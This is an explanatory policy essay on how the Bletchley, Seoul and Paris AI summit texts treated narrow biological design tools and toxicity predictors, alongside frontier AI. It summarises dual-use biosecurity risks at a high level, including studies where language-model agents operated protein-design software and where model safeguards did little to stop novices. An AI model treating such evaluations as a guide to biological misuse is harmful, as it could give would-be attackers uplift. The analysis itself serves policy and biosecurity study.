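# How the Bletchley, Seoul and Paris AI summits treated narrow dangerous AI tools

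## Narrow AI, frontier AI and biological design tools

Between November 2023 and February 2025, governments held three international summits on artificial intelligence: at Bletchley Park in England, in Seoul and in Paris. They also commissioned a series of scientific reports on AI safety. Most of this work dealt with general-purpose AI, the kind behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. But some AI tools that do only one kind of work, such as designing proteins, could also help someone cause grave harm. Whether the summits covered those tools depends largely on how the documents define a few terms, and the definitions differ between documents.

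### Breadth and harm

The UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023), an introduction to the Bletchley meeting, defines narrow AI as a system designed for "a single task or narrow set of tasks", whose learning does not automatically transfer to anything else. Chess programs and software that reads mammograms are both narrow. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (2024), by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio with a group of 75 experts, defines general-purpose AI as AI that can perform, or be adapted to perform, a wide variety of tasks, but does not specify how many tasks that requires. Developers often take a broad model and retrain it slightly for one job, and the report still counts a system built on the retrained model as general-purpose.

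The UK government used "frontier AI" to mean highly capable general-purpose models that match or exceed the abilities of the most advanced models of the day. The capability threshold therefore changes every few months. A model that can only design proteins does not qualify, even if it is the best in the world at designing them.

Neither condition measures how much damage a system could help someone do. A model with a single function can be far more useful to a would-be poisoner than a weak chatbot that can talk about thousands of subjects, if that function is the missing piece. In practice, breadth and potential for harm go together often enough that starting with the broadest, most capable models is reasonable, but there are exceptions. *How the UK Government should address the misuse risk*, a policy paper by Smith, Rose and colleagues for the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think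 tank, described AI tools for biology as "narrow but highly capable", and the UK's scope diagram for Bletchley left room for a few narrow systems.

### What a biological design tool does

Jonas Sandbrink, a biosecurity researcher at Oxford, coined the term "biological design tool" in *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* (2023) for systems trained on biological data that can help design proteins or other biological agents. Usage has since loosened. *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), a briefing from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, uses the umbrella term "biological tools", which also covers software that only analyses or predicts.

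A protein is a chain of amino acids, which biologists write as a string of letters. The chain folds into a three-dimensional shape, which largely determines what the protein does. AlphaFold, from Google DeepMind, takes in the string and predicts the shape. ProteinMPNN does the reverse, taking in a shape and returning strings that should fold into it. Other tools start from a goal. *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models* (2026), a survey by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI development, gives examples that include generating a protein that will bind to a given site, or a small molecule that will attach to a given protein, which is roughly what a drug does.

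A biological design tool produces a file, and a laboratory still has to make what the file describes. Designs often fail at that stage, as the second *International AI Safety Report* points out (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), but testing a batch of computer-generated candidates is still much faster than working them out by hand.

Nearly all ordinary use of these tools is medical or scientific. *Agentic BAIM-LLM Evaluation (ABLE)* (Cai, Jeyapragasan and colleagues, 2026) lists new antibiotics, faster vaccine development and enzymes designed from scratch as applications. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) reports that during the Covid-19 pandemic researchers used protein language models, which learn from amino-acid strings much as a chatbot learns from text, to predict how the virus would evolve and to speed up work on vaccines and treatments. It also cites a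 count of 1,107 AI-enabled biological tools in 76 countries, with almost as many released in 2023 and 2024 as in the previous four years together. These tools pose a dual-use problem, because a forecast of how a virus will escape immunity helps a vaccine designer but could also help someone who wants the virus to escape.

### Wider access and a higher ceiling

Sandbrink's 2023 paper gave the policy debate its basic distinction between large language models and biological design tools. He argued that large language models mainly let more people do what experts can already do, by gathering scattered knowledge, explaining it at the reader's level and helping when an experiment goes wrong. His historical example is Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult whose attempts to make biological weapons failed partly because its lead scientist misunderstood things that a tutor could have explained.

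The main risk from biological design tools is that they might let a skilled group make a more dangerous agent than it could have made before. They are hard to use and of little value to someone without training and a laboratory. They might also weaken existing defences. Companies that sell synthetic DNA screen orders by comparing them with known dangerous sequences, and the sequence of a newly designed agent may not resemble any of these.

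Sandbrink set this out as a grid, in which language models alone give existing capabilities to more people, design tools alone give greater capabilities to the same few people, and the two together give greater capabilities to more people. He called many of these risks speculative. He also allowed that design tools could themselves lower barriers one day, if their designs worked without laboratory testing.

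Chatbots and biological design tools call for different remedies. A company that runs a chatbot can watch for worrying requests and refuse them. Most users of design tools are legitimate scientists, who often run a downloaded copy on their own machines, so there may be no company monitoring requests. A safety regime built around chatbots would do a good deal to limit who can cause harm, but little to limit how severe that harm could be.

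Evidence has since emerged on both access and the ceiling, with more on access. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that novices using language models often performed at or above expert level on computer-based biology tasks, and that the models' safeguards did little to stop them. The study did not directly test laboratory work. On the ceiling, Bengio and colleagues report that researchers used a biological model to generate a substantially modified virus, which infects bacteria rather than people, and that this was the first design of its kind at the scale of a whole genome.

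### Agents that operate the tools

Sandbrink expected people to use design tools through language models, and by 2026 this had partly happened. The change came with AI agents, which are language models that use software tools to carry out, on their own, tasks with many steps.

*Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* (Lee, Worland and colleagues, 2026), a study from the research organisation RAND, tested seven LLM agents. Many scored at or near 80% when asked which tool performs a given function. Scores fell when the question described a realistic project and left the agent to work out what the project needed. The agents could also run two biological tools, though not reliably, and the closed models frequently refused.

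Cai and colleagues split a protein-design project with misuse potential into eight steps, ran 15 models through each step ten times, and gave three of the tasks to human specialists for comparison. Seven models, all from Anthropic and OpenAI, refused every step. The two best performers completed four steps perfectly on every run. They scored 0.86 and 0.76 out of 1 on operating the design software, compared with 0.86 for the specialists, but only 0.20 and 0.30 on devising a design strategy.

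Only one model ever got a perfect score on each of the eight steps. Cai and colleagues suggest estimating the chance of completing the whole project by multiplying the success rates for each step, which gives this model a little under 3%. That figure is too high, because later steps came with the correct answers to earlier ones where they were needed. However, all 15 models date from 2025 and agents have improved a great deal since, so the 3% is a poor guide to what a current model could do.

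So the two risks can now arise in one system. The Frontier Model Forum's main concern is that an agent may both lower the skill needed to use a tool and help an expert get more out of it. Agents still rely on separate, purpose-built tools such as ProteinMPNN, and *AIxBio Horizon Scan Spring 2026*, from the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a security non-profit, found that such tools still outperform large foundation models on specific tasks. A refusal built into the agent stops a novice who depends on it, but not a specialist who can run the tool unaided. It is unclear how much the combination adds to the overall danger, and Bengio and colleagues found little research on the question.

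### Who builds the tools, and how they release them

A handful of wealthy companies build most frontier models. Biological tools come mainly from universities, followed by research institutes and companies, according to Epoch AI's survey of 1,196 models released since September 2024. Companies make up a larger share of the 72 models that Epoch AI judged notable, but that group includes the big developers' language models, which raises the corporate share. The survey also covers little of what drug companies build and don't release. A government can invite the heads of the main AI companies to a summit and ask them for promises, but it has no comparable way to reach hundreds of academic groups.

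The difference in computing power is just as large. The UK government's discussion paper for the Bletchley summit, *Frontier AI*, put the total cost of developing a leading model at tens of millions of pounds. By 2026 Bengio and colleagues put it at hundreds of millions of dollars. Epoch AI could estimate training compute for only some biological models. Training those models took between 10<sup>17</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> arithmetic operations, or from about a day on a single graphics chip to a run costing several million dollars. The largest used about a hundredth of the compute that a frontier model uses.

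Any rule that identifies dangerous models by the computing power used to train them will therefore miss these tools unless it sets a lower threshold for them. The United States had such a threshold until President Trump revoked the 2023 executive order on AI in January 2025. As Epoch AI's *Biological Sequence Models in the Context of the AI Directives* explains, the order required developers to report on models trained mainly on biological sequences with more than 10<sup>23</sup> operations, a thousandth of its general threshold. Computing power is in any case a rough guide to danger in this field, where Epoch AI thinks the amount and quality of data limit progress more than computing power does.

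Makers of biological tools tend to publish their models, as scientists do, while frontier companies mostly keep their best models on their own servers. In Epoch AI's survey of biological models, 58% come with the code needed to run them, 46% come with their training data, and only 3.8% are available solely through an interface that the developer controls. Sources differ on how many have open weights, the trained parameters that let anyone run or alter a model. Epoch AI found them for 23% of models, whereas Bengio and colleagues write that most biological AI tools are open-weight. Part of the gap may come from what each of them counted, since Epoch AI's database includes many minor models. Nobody can recall weights once they are released, and others build on them. About one in five models in the survey is an adaptation of an earlier one. Few of the tools have any documented safeguards.

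### Two test cases

Models like AlphaFold are hard to classify as narrow or general-purpose because they do many tasks within a single field, structural biology. Researchers have adapted structure predictors to study how proteins interact, find where drugs might bind and design new molecules. Whether that counts as a "wide variety" of tasks depends on whether the tasks must span different fields. The UK government's discussion paper for Bletchley set AlphaFold aside as a powerful narrow system. Seven months later, Bengio's group named AlphaFold 3, a newer version, as an example of general-purpose AI. Epoch AI classifies AlphaFold as a "specialized" model.

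The other is a model that only predicts how toxic a molecule is from a description of it. Drug companies use such predictions to drop dangerous candidates early. The model is not general-purpose under any definition in use, and because it learns from chemical data, it is not a biological design tool in Sandbrink's strict sense either. Yet Sandbrink opened his paper with a demonstration that a drug-discovery tool could produce blueprints for plausible new chemical weapons, though a blueprint is still far from a weapon. Bengio and colleagues also describe an early experiment in which trivial changes turned a tool for reducing toxicity into one for increasing it. A document that classifies AI only by breadth will not cover this model, however much harm it could do.

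### The three summits

The United Kingdom hosted the first summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023, with about 100 participants. The governments there issued a joint declaration and agreed to support an international scientific report chaired by Bengio. The United Kingdom had also published the introduction and the discussion paper.

South Korea and the United Kingdom held the second summit in Seoul in May 2024. Governments issued statements, AI companies made a set of voluntary commitments, and Bengio's group presented its interim report. France hosted the third, the AI Action Summit, in Paris in February 2025, with India as co-chair. Its main product was another joint statement. The first full *International AI Safety Report* (2025) had come out the month before. RAND and the Nuclear Threat Initiative jointly ran a biosecurity workshop on the sidelines of the summit, according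 to *Biosecurity Governance Across Uncertain Artificial Intelligence Futures* (Attal-Juncqua, Mahoney and colleagues, 2025).

None of the declarations, statements or commitments is legally binding. The next summit took place in India in February 2026, the same month Bengio and colleagues published the second full report.

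## The Bletchley summit and "relevant specific narrow AI"

The UK government published its introduction to the Bletchley summit in September 2023 and updated it on 31 October, the day before the meeting began. The document said the summit would cover frontier AI and, "in some cases", "specific narrow AI" with potentially dangerous capabilities. It gave as reasons for including narrow systems that nobody could know how narrow or general the riskiest AI of the future would be, and that general systems might create new risks by using narrow ones as tools. AI agents have since begun to operate biological tools, which supports the second reason.

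The government's wording was less precise than its reasoning. In the same passage, it used "narrow AI systems" as another name for particular uses of the technology, so a reader could take the phrase to mean a chatbot used in a hospital rather than a separate model built for one job. Three of the summit's five objectives mention frontier AI and none mentions narrow AI. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Safety Summit Faces Criticisms for Narrow Focus*, which covered the September version, reported that the event would deal only with frontier AI.

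### The scope diagram and the discussion paper

The government also drew the scope as a diagram with four boxes. The two in scope are frontier AI, such as cutting-edge large language models, and narrow AI with dangerous capabilities, such as "AI models for bioengineering". The two out of scope are low-risk narrow AI and foundation models below the frontier. A foundation model learns from broad data, and developers can adapt it to many tasks.

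In the diagram, whether a narrow system is in scope depends on how dangerous it is, and whether a general one is in scope depends on how advanced it is. An older chatbot is therefore out of scope even if someone could misuse it, while a small protein-design model is in scope if it is dangerous. The government did not explain how anyone would establish that a model is dangerous. It is also unclear whether an older general model is in scope after someone retrains it on biological data. Still, the bioengineering models are the only example of an in-scope narrow system in any of the Bletchley texts.

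The UK government's discussion paper on frontier AI, published in October, reproduces this diagram but covers only one of the two boxes that are in scope. Just below the diagram, the government explained that it had excluded powerful narrow systems like AlphaGo, AlphaFold and DALL·E 3 because they cannot perform as wide a variety of tasks. AlphaGo plays a board game and DALL·E 3 makes pictures, so the three have little in common except their lack of breadth. The government did not base the exclusion on how dangerous they are, which is the diagram's criterion for narrow systems. A background paper can reasonably cover less than the meeting it supports, and the government stated that this one was not a policy position. But the government's own survey of the risks therefore omitted most of what a delegate would have needed to know about narrow systems.

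The exception is one paragraph on "dual use science", where the government noted that people can combine frontier models with narrower biological design tools, such as AlphaFold2 and the protein designer RFdiffusion. AlphaFold is therefore both a system the paper does not cover and one of its examples of a tool that could add to biological risk. According to the paragraph, such tools could already generate new proteins with single, simple functions and help engineer biological agents with combinations of desired properties. Frontier AI could give the tools instructions and make them more accessible. Developers often release them as open source, which makes safeguards hard to apply. The paper's forecasts of future capabilities and its assessment of the danger then return to frontier AI and do not discuss design tools again.

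### The sentence in the Declaration

Twenty-eight countries and the European Union agreed *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) on the first day. It mentions narrow AI once, in a sentence about the "particular safety risks" that arise at the "frontier" of AI. The sentence defines the frontier as highly capable general-purpose models, "as well as relevant specific narrow AI that could exhibit capabilities that cause harm". The definition ends with the condition "which match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models".

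As worded, the Bletchley Declaration's definition of the AI frontier includes dangerous narrow tools. The UK's introduction to the summit instead uses "frontier AI" for general-purpose models only and adds narrow AI separately. The difference matters because most of what governments promised at Bletchley concerns frontier AI.

The signatories did not define "relevant" or "specific". The phrase about capabilities that cause harm does not require the harm to be serious or to have happened, so on its own it would cover thousands of everyday systems, including software that wrongly rejects job applicants. Either the word "relevant" or the condition at the end must therefore limit it.

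It is unclear whether that condition applies to narrow AI. The phrase about narrow systems is set off by dashes, and without it the text is almost exactly the UK's definition of frontier AI, in which the condition applies to general-purpose models. The drafters probably started from that definition and inserted the phrase, in which case a narrow tool doesn't have to meet the condition. But the condition comes after both kinds of system, and it is just as natural to read it as covering both.

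If it does cover both, the next problem is what to compare a narrow tool with. There are at least three possibilities:

- **The leading general models, across the board.** No narrow tool can match GPT-4's range, so the mention of narrow AI would be empty.
- **The leading general models, at the tool's own task.** Almost any specialist tool would have passed in 2023, as a chess program easily beat GPT-4 at chess. The condition would exclude very little.
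- **The best tools in the same field.** This gives the most sensible result, but a tool would drop out of scope as soon as a better one appeared, although it would be no less dangerous than before.

The UK seems to have had the last of these in mind, at least by the following February. *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2024), the UK government's response to a public consultation, defined "highly capable narrow AI" as foundation models that do a narrow set of tasks, normally within a field such as biology, and applied the "match or exceed" test to them directly. It added that such models would generally be superhuman at those tasks, which suggests a comparison within the tool's own field. This is one signatory's later view, though, and the other governments may have understood the sentence differently.

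The Declaration gives no example of a narrow system and does not mention the bioengineering models in the UK's diagram. In a later sentence, the signatories say they are especially concerned about the risks in biotechnology and cybersecurity. A reader who had not seen the diagram would have little reason to think of protein-design software.

Nearly all the duties in the Declaration refer to frontier AI. Those who develop "frontier AI capabilities" have a particularly strong responsibility for safety, including through testing. The governments' agenda is for "addressing frontier AI risk", and the research network they agreed to support is for frontier AI safety. One agenda item calls for more transparency from private actors developing frontier capabilities, which leaves out the universities that build most biological tools, even if narrow tools count as frontier AI. The main exception is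 a passage encouraging "all relevant actors" to be open about their plans to measure, monitor and mitigate potentially harmful capabilities, which could include a university laboratory. Developers of narrow tools therefore share the strong responsibility for safety only if their tools count as frontier AI. Otherwise, little in the Declaration applies to them beyond that encouragement.

### What became of the mention

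Nobody at the summit seems to have acted on the broader reading. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023) summarises the eight roundtable discussions held on the first day. All eight summaries deal with frontier models or with AI in general, and none mentions a narrow tool. The roundtable on misuse, chaired by the Canadian minister François-Philippe Champagne, discussed biological weapons, but its summary attributes the risk to GPT-4 and equivalent systems, which make it "slightly easier" for less sophisticated people to carry out attacks, including by designing biological or chemical weapons. This covers Sandbrink's concern about wider access but not his concern about a higher ceiling of harm.

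Another roundtable, chaired by Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, came closer to discussing narrow tools. Participants noted that models would be able to gain capabilities by connecting to other systems, and that nobody can withdraw an open model after its release. Both points apply to biological design tools, but the roundtable's subject was advances in frontier AI. In *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1*, written for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, Michael Frank thought the scepticism about open models was aimed almost entirely at Llama 2, Meta's language model. The roundtable summaries are only short lists of points, so someone may have brought up narrow tools without it being recorded.

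Official accounts of the Declaration soon also left out the narrow systems. The UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) said the Declaration recognised a need for collaborative action on frontier AI safety. A week later, a ministerial statement to the UK Parliament called it a mutual understanding of frontier AI. The definition of frontier AI that companies accepted at Seoul the following May covers only general-purpose models.

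Some narrow systems did fall within the founding remit of the UK AI Safety Institute, which the government set up during the summit to test advanced AI. The definitions at the end of the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) include narrow AI designed for a specific task if it has "high potential for harm". This is clearer than the Declaration, because it sets a higher threshold for harm and does not require the tool to match the capabilities of other models. The government added that the summit had the same scope, which is the best evidence that the host considered dangerous narrow tools covered.

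The institute's plans still pointed towards general models. Its evaluations would cover AI's help with biological and chemical science, but the government expected them to depend on access to frontier systems, and named leading AI companies as the industry partners. In a letter to a House of Lords committee, published as *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update* (2023), Michelle Donelan, the minister responsible, described the institute's scope without mentioning narrow systems. According to the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, the institute's first task was to set up ways of testing powerful new models before launch.

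Smith and colleagues later urged the institute to explicitly include biological tools in its research, which suggests that the line in the remit had not settled whether the institute would study them. They also doubted that evaluations, the institute's main method, were yet a practical way to assess such tools. They recommended regular reviews of the scientific literature, with expert advice. If they are right, adding narrow systems to a testing body's remit achieves little unless that body also uses other methods.

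### The case for a tight focus

The idea of frontier AI, and the decision to leave narrow models out of it, predate the summit. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart et al., July 2023), whose contributors included staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, defined frontier models as highly capable foundation models that could have dangerous capabilities. It excluded narrow models "even when these models could have sufficiently dangerous capabilities". It argued that general models need special rules because dangerous abilities can emerge in them unexpectedly. By contrast, it said, somebody who builds a model to make compounds more toxic or pathogens more virulent intends or at least foresees the harm, so more targeted regulation may be a better fit. The paper held that existing law should already cover the deliberate creation of such models, and that where it did not, changing it would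 be "appropriate and urgent".

This argument works for a model that someone builds to do harm. It is much weaker for biological design tools, which scientists build for medicine and others might later misuse. The paper cites a good counterexample, a narrow drug-discovery system that had proposed more than 40,000 candidate toxic molecules. Anderljung and colleagues used it to show that dangerous chemical capabilities were starting to emerge, but their definition excludes it.

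*The AI Safety Summit and Frontier AI* (2023), an article by the London law firm Bristows published on the eve of the summit, traced much of the summit's focus to this paper. The article noted that the definition omits models designed specifically to increase a compound's toxicity.

The UK government mainly defended its focus against a different complaint, made by many critics, that the summit neglected harms AI was already causing, such as bias. *After the Summit* (2023) quotes the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, as saying that many in industry, academia and civil society found the focus too narrow. Michael Birtwhistle of the same institute told PoliticsHome that the original proposal had focused heavily on existential risk and biosecurity, and that the government had since widened it to issues such as misinformation. The government replied that other international bodies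 and national regulators were already dealing with those harms, and that a small meeting allowed a more focused discussion. This is a fair answer on bias and misinformation, but it doesn't cover biological design tools, because the government named no other forum for them.

The government gave a more relevant reason in its February 2024 consultation response, which said that an existing regulator is more likely to cover a narrow system effectively than a general one. It argued that new duties should start with developers of general-purpose models, because their legal responsibilities were the least clear, and that developers of highly capable narrow systems might need duties later. An existing regulator could plausibly cover software that a company sells to hospitals, but it is harder to see which one would be responsible for a protein-design model that a university laboratory puts online.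 The government did make screening synthetic DNA a priority for 2024, which could catch some dangerous designs whichever tool produced them. By August 2026, its approach to AI misuse still consisted of guidance for firms, according to The Star's *UK plans safeguards to stop terrorists using AI for bioweapons* (2026).

Rules written for general models would have been hard to apply to narrow tools anyway. In *Towards Responsible Governance of Biological Design Tools*, Moulange, Alexanian and colleagues (2023) estimated that training the protein-folding model RoseTTAFold, for example, would cost about $10,000, compared with a reported $63 million for GPT-4. Training RoseTTAFold took at most 3.7 × 10<sup>20</sup> operations, about 1/270 of even the special US reporting threshold for biological models. They also found no agreement on which tools are dangerous, and called for precise definitions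 of a "biological design tool of concern".

However, they knew of no public record of anyone using a design tool to make a weapon, and they expected the risk to come first from states and other well-equipped groups. This supports the UK's choice to start with frontier models, but it does not explain why governments mentioned narrow systems in the Declaration without deciding which ones they meant. Some later writers have used a broader definition. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), for example, includes models at the frontier of "general-purpose or specialized domains".

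### AlphaFold and the toxicity predictor

How the Bletchley texts treat AlphaFold, and a model that only predicts how toxic a molecule is, depends on which text one picks up.

| Text | AlphaFold | Toxicity predictor |
|---|---|---|
| UK introduction and scope diagram | In scope if dangerous | In scope if dangerous |
| Discussion paper | Excluded by name, but mentioned as a tool to combine with frontier AI | Excluded as a narrow system |
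| Bletchley Declaration | Covered on most readings, if it could cause harm | Depends on the "match or exceed" condition |
| Roundtable summaries | Absent | Absent |
| UK AI Safety Institute's remit | Included if its potential for harm is high | Included if its potential for harm is high |
| UK consultation response, 2024 | Probably "highly capable narrow AI" | Probably not |

The Declaration separates the two most sharply if its final condition refers to the best tools in the same field. AlphaFold would have passed in 2023 because it was a leader in structural biology. An ordinary toxicity predictor, of the kind many drug companies use, would have failed, even though someone could misuse it just as easily as the best one. The 2024 response also counts only foundation models as highly capable narrow AI, which probably excludes a small model trained for one prediction. It is debatable whether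 even AlphaFold qualifies, since the response's glossary requires a foundation model to be adaptable to a wide range of tasks.

The texts whose only criterion is danger could easily produce the opposite result. Researchers had already shown how a drug-discovery system could propose toxic compounds, while the case against AlphaFold rested mostly on what people might do by combining it with other tools.

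## Seoul's risk thresholds and the Paris statement

At the Seoul summit on 21 and 22 May 2024, governments considered how much AI risk is too much. Leaders of ten countries and the European Union signed the Seoul Declaration (2024), which has an annex on safety science. The next day, ministers from 27 countries and the EU agreed to the longer *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024). Sixteen AI developers separately accepted a set of voluntary commitments. China took part in the talks but is not among the ministerial signatories listed in the UK government's press release from the last day, *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*.

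The ministers planned to work out the point at which a model's risks would be severe without appropriate mitigations. According to the UK government, countries had never before agreed to develop shared thresholds of this kind. One example the ministers gave of a severe risk was a model helping with chemical and biological weapons, and some narrow tools could plausibly provide such help. Whether the thresholds would apply to those tools depends on the meaning of "frontier AI", which the ministers did not define.

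### The ministers' wording

Paragraph 1.1 of the Ministerial Statement is the broadest. In it, the ministers call it imperative to guard against "the full spectrum of AI risks", including risks from "current and frontier" models, and encourage everyone who develops or deploys AI to assess and reduce the harm it might do. A protein-design model is clearly current AI, so the paragraph covers its makers, though it only encourages them to act.

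In paragraph 1.2 the ministers drop the word "current" and refer only to frontier AI. They recognise a role for governments in setting up frameworks to manage its risks, promoting outside evaluations of it, and identifying thresholds for it. Their preceding wording also covered other systems, so the narrowing looks deliberate, although summit texts drafted overnight are not always worded that carefully.

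In paragraph 1.3, the ministers state that severe risks could arise if a model were able to "meaningfully assist non-state actors" in developing, producing, acquiring or using chemical or biological weapons, or the means of delivering them. They affirm the importance of acting consistently with the Chemical Weapons Convention, the Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention and UN Security Council Resolution 1540, which obliges states to keep such weapons away from non-state actors. Under paragraph W3, near the end, governments would work with companies, civil society and academia to identify the thresholds and define the dangerous capabilities. They hoped to have proposals ready before the Paris summit.

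The description of the harm applies regardless of how many tasks a model can do. It would cover both a design tool that helped a terrorist group make a pathogen more dangerous and a chatbot that gave the group instructions for doing so. But the thresholds are for frontier AI. If that means general-purpose AI, a government could find a capability unacceptably risky in the next large language model and have no agreed way to judge the same capability in a narrow tool that a university releases for free.

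The description leaves a gap by mentioning only non-state actors, because Moulange and colleagues had expected the risk from design tools to come first from states and other well-equipped groups. The ministers may have thought that the treaties already covered states.

Most ministers probably understood "frontier AI" in a sense that leaves out narrow AI. The two host governments had announced the companies' commitments, which define the term that way, only a day earlier. The Bletchley Declaration had counted some narrow AI as part of the frontier, and the ministers did acknowledge Bletchley's achievements, so a generous reader could carry that meaning over.

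Assessments can still cover biological tools indirectly. The ministers list "the broader system into which an AI model may be integrated" among the things to consider when assessing a frontier model. An AI agent that operates a protein-design tool is part of such a system. An evaluator could therefore consider the tool when a frontier model is running it, but not when a biologist is.

### What the companies signed

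In AGORA's copy of the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), the companies define frontier AI much as the UK government had the year before, as "highly capable general-purpose AI models or systems" that match or exceed the most advanced ones. The definition leaves out Bletchley's phrase about narrow AI, and the companies added that all references to AI models in the commitments mean frontier models only.

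Nine of the 16 original signatories are American: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. TechRepublic's *AI Seoul Summit* also lists two from South Korea (Naver and Samsung Electronics), two from the United Arab Emirates (G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute), and one each from Canada (Cohere), France (Mistral AI) and China (Zhipu.ai). Nvidia, Magic AI and the Chinese companies MiniMax and 01.ai joined on 7 February 2025 (MLex, 2025), bringing the total to 20. No university signed, and neither did any company that specialises in biological models.

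The commitments are fairly demanding for the models they cover. Each signatory promised to publish a safety framework before the Paris summit, to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the model's risks below those thresholds. Google signed, and its subsidiary Google DeepMind makes AlphaFold, but Google's promises apply to AlphaFold only if it counts as frontier AI. More signatories would not close this gap, because it comes from which models the commitments cover.

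The toxicity predictor fits the harm the ministers described better than AlphaFold does, because they named chemical weapons and AlphaFold would help a weapon-maker mainly in combination with other tools.

The toxicity predictor is too narrow to be frontier AI under the companies' definition, because it does only one thing. AlphaFold has a stronger case, since Bengio's group counted AlphaFold 3 as general-purpose, but it would also have to match the most advanced models across a wide variety of tasks, and it does not come close. On the likeliest reading, both models therefore fall outside the thresholds, and the toxicity predictor is further outside even though it better fits the ministers' description of harm.

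### Reasons to stop at frontier AI

One reason for the narrower scope is that sixteen signatures were enough to cover most of the best-known developers of general models, but could not do the same for biological tools. This is a good reason to begin company pledges with frontier AI, but a weaker reason to limit the governments' thresholds, which don't need developers' signatures. The ministers wrote of evaluating models "developed in our jurisdictions", and a university, like OpenAI, is within some government's jurisdiction.

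The ministers' references to the weapons conventions suggest another defence of the narrow scope, but a weak one. The conventions ban these weapons however someone designs them, so anyone who used a toxicity predictor to make a nerve agent would already be breaking the law in most countries. However, they do not specify what a laboratory must check before it puts a model online. Attal-Juncqua and colleagues note that norms such as the Biological Weapons Convention predate current AI and are not well suited to the challenges it raises. The conventions also cover someone who makes a weapon with a chatbot's help, so if they were reason enough to leave out narrow tools, they would be reason enough to leave out chatbots, which the ministers did not do.

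A more persuasive argument is that novices will mostly reach specialised tools through general-purpose language models, so a refusal by the language model blocks their easiest route. This also fits the ministers' focus on non-state actors, few of whom have access to a protein engineer. The companies promised to consider foreseeable misuse and the context in which they deploy their models, so a thorough developer would test its model with biological tools attached. The argument does not apply to skilled users, and it holds only if the general model's safeguards work.

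### What company pledges cannot reach

Academic groups that publish their tools openly would gain little even from copying the commitments. The companies promised, for example, to protect "unreleased model weights" and to keep assessing risk across a model's lifecycle. A laboratory cannot protect weights it has already published, so any useful check has to come before release.

In *AI and biosecurity* (2024), Zhu, Ng and colleagues, from Johns Hopkins University and elsewhere, called developers' voluntary commitments to evaluate biological models "meaningful and important" but said they "cannot stand alone". They also described biological models as general-purpose, because the same model that designs a harmless virus to deliver gene therapy could be used to design a more dangerous one that evades vaccines. The companies' Seoul commitments use "general-purpose" for models that can perform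 a wide variety of tasks. Zhu and colleagues use it to mean that one ability can serve good or bad ends, so their usage also covers the models that the Seoul definition leaves out.

Governments could have defined the tools by what they do, as the US AI Safety Institute did later in 2024 when it asked for views on the safety of "chem-bio" models. According to Rosetta Commons (2025), a community of scientists who develop protein-modelling software, the request covered any AI model that can help analyse, predict or generate "novel chemical or biological sequences, structures, or functions". AlphaFold easily fits that definition, and a toxicity predictor very probably does. But so does most of the AI that a drug company uses, so the definition would need a test of danger alongside it. The ministers at Seoul had such a test in paragraph 1.3 but applied it to a different class of models.

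So covering only frontier AI makes sense for the companies' promises but is harder to defend for the governments' thresholds. The ministers' best excuse for leaving out biological tools is that nobody yet knew which ones should be above the thresholds, but they had not worked that out for frontier models either, and they gave themselves until the Paris summit to make proposals.

### The protein designers' own commitments

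The people who build the tools had made their own promises two months before Seoul. The Institute for Protein Design at the University of Washington held a meeting on AI safety in October 2023, shortly before Bletchley, and the discussions led to *Community Values, Guiding Principles, and Commitments for the Responsible Development of AI* (2024), published on 8 March. According to UW Medicine's *Protein designers join call for responsible AI development*, more than 100 senior scientists from over 20 countries signed at first. By April 2025 there were 186 signatories. Most are academics, including David Baker, whose institute created RFdiffusion and ProteinMPNN, but some work at companies such as Microsoft, Ginkgo Bioworks and Profluent Bio.

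The signatories made ten commitments, which include continuing to evaluate their protein-design software for risks, reporting concerning research practices, and buying synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen orders for hazards. They regard DNA manufacture as a key checkpoint. The Institute for Protein Design's *Responsible AI in Protein Science* goes further and calls for all synthesised DNA to be screened and logged.

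These commitments cover the academic tool builders that the Seoul pledges miss, but they are much looser. The companies promised to set thresholds in advance and publish them, while the scientists are to carry out their commitments in whatever ways are "appropriate for them". The scientists favour openness by default and would limit access only to systems with "identified meaningful and unresolved risks", so a developer who makes little effort to look for risks will find little reason to restrict access. They also signed as individuals, so their employers are not bound. GeekWire reported that Google DeepMind's researchers were not among the early signatories, although the company said it had consulted widely before releasing AlphaFold. Two people from Google DeepMind had signed by April 2025, but their signatures do not commit the company.

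This approach does not address the risk from the toxicity predictor, because the tool does not design proteins and screening DNA orders will not stop somebody from making a toxic chemical.

Work on the scientists' commitments continued outside the summits. In January 2025, a month before Paris, specialists in protein design and biosecurity met and wrote the *Responsible Biodesign Workshop* recommendations for scientists, policy staff and funders.

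### The Paris statement

At the Paris summit on 10 and 11 February 2025, participants adopted the *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), which sets out six priorities, including wider access to AI, avoiding market concentration, and sustainability. Only one short paragraph deals with safety. The signatories commend the Bletchley and Seoul summits, note the voluntary commitments made there, and say they will keep addressing AI's risks to "information integrity" and working on transparency. They do not mention biology, weapons, thresholds, narrow AI or frontier AI, so they dropped the whole subject of severe risk rather than narrow tools in particular.

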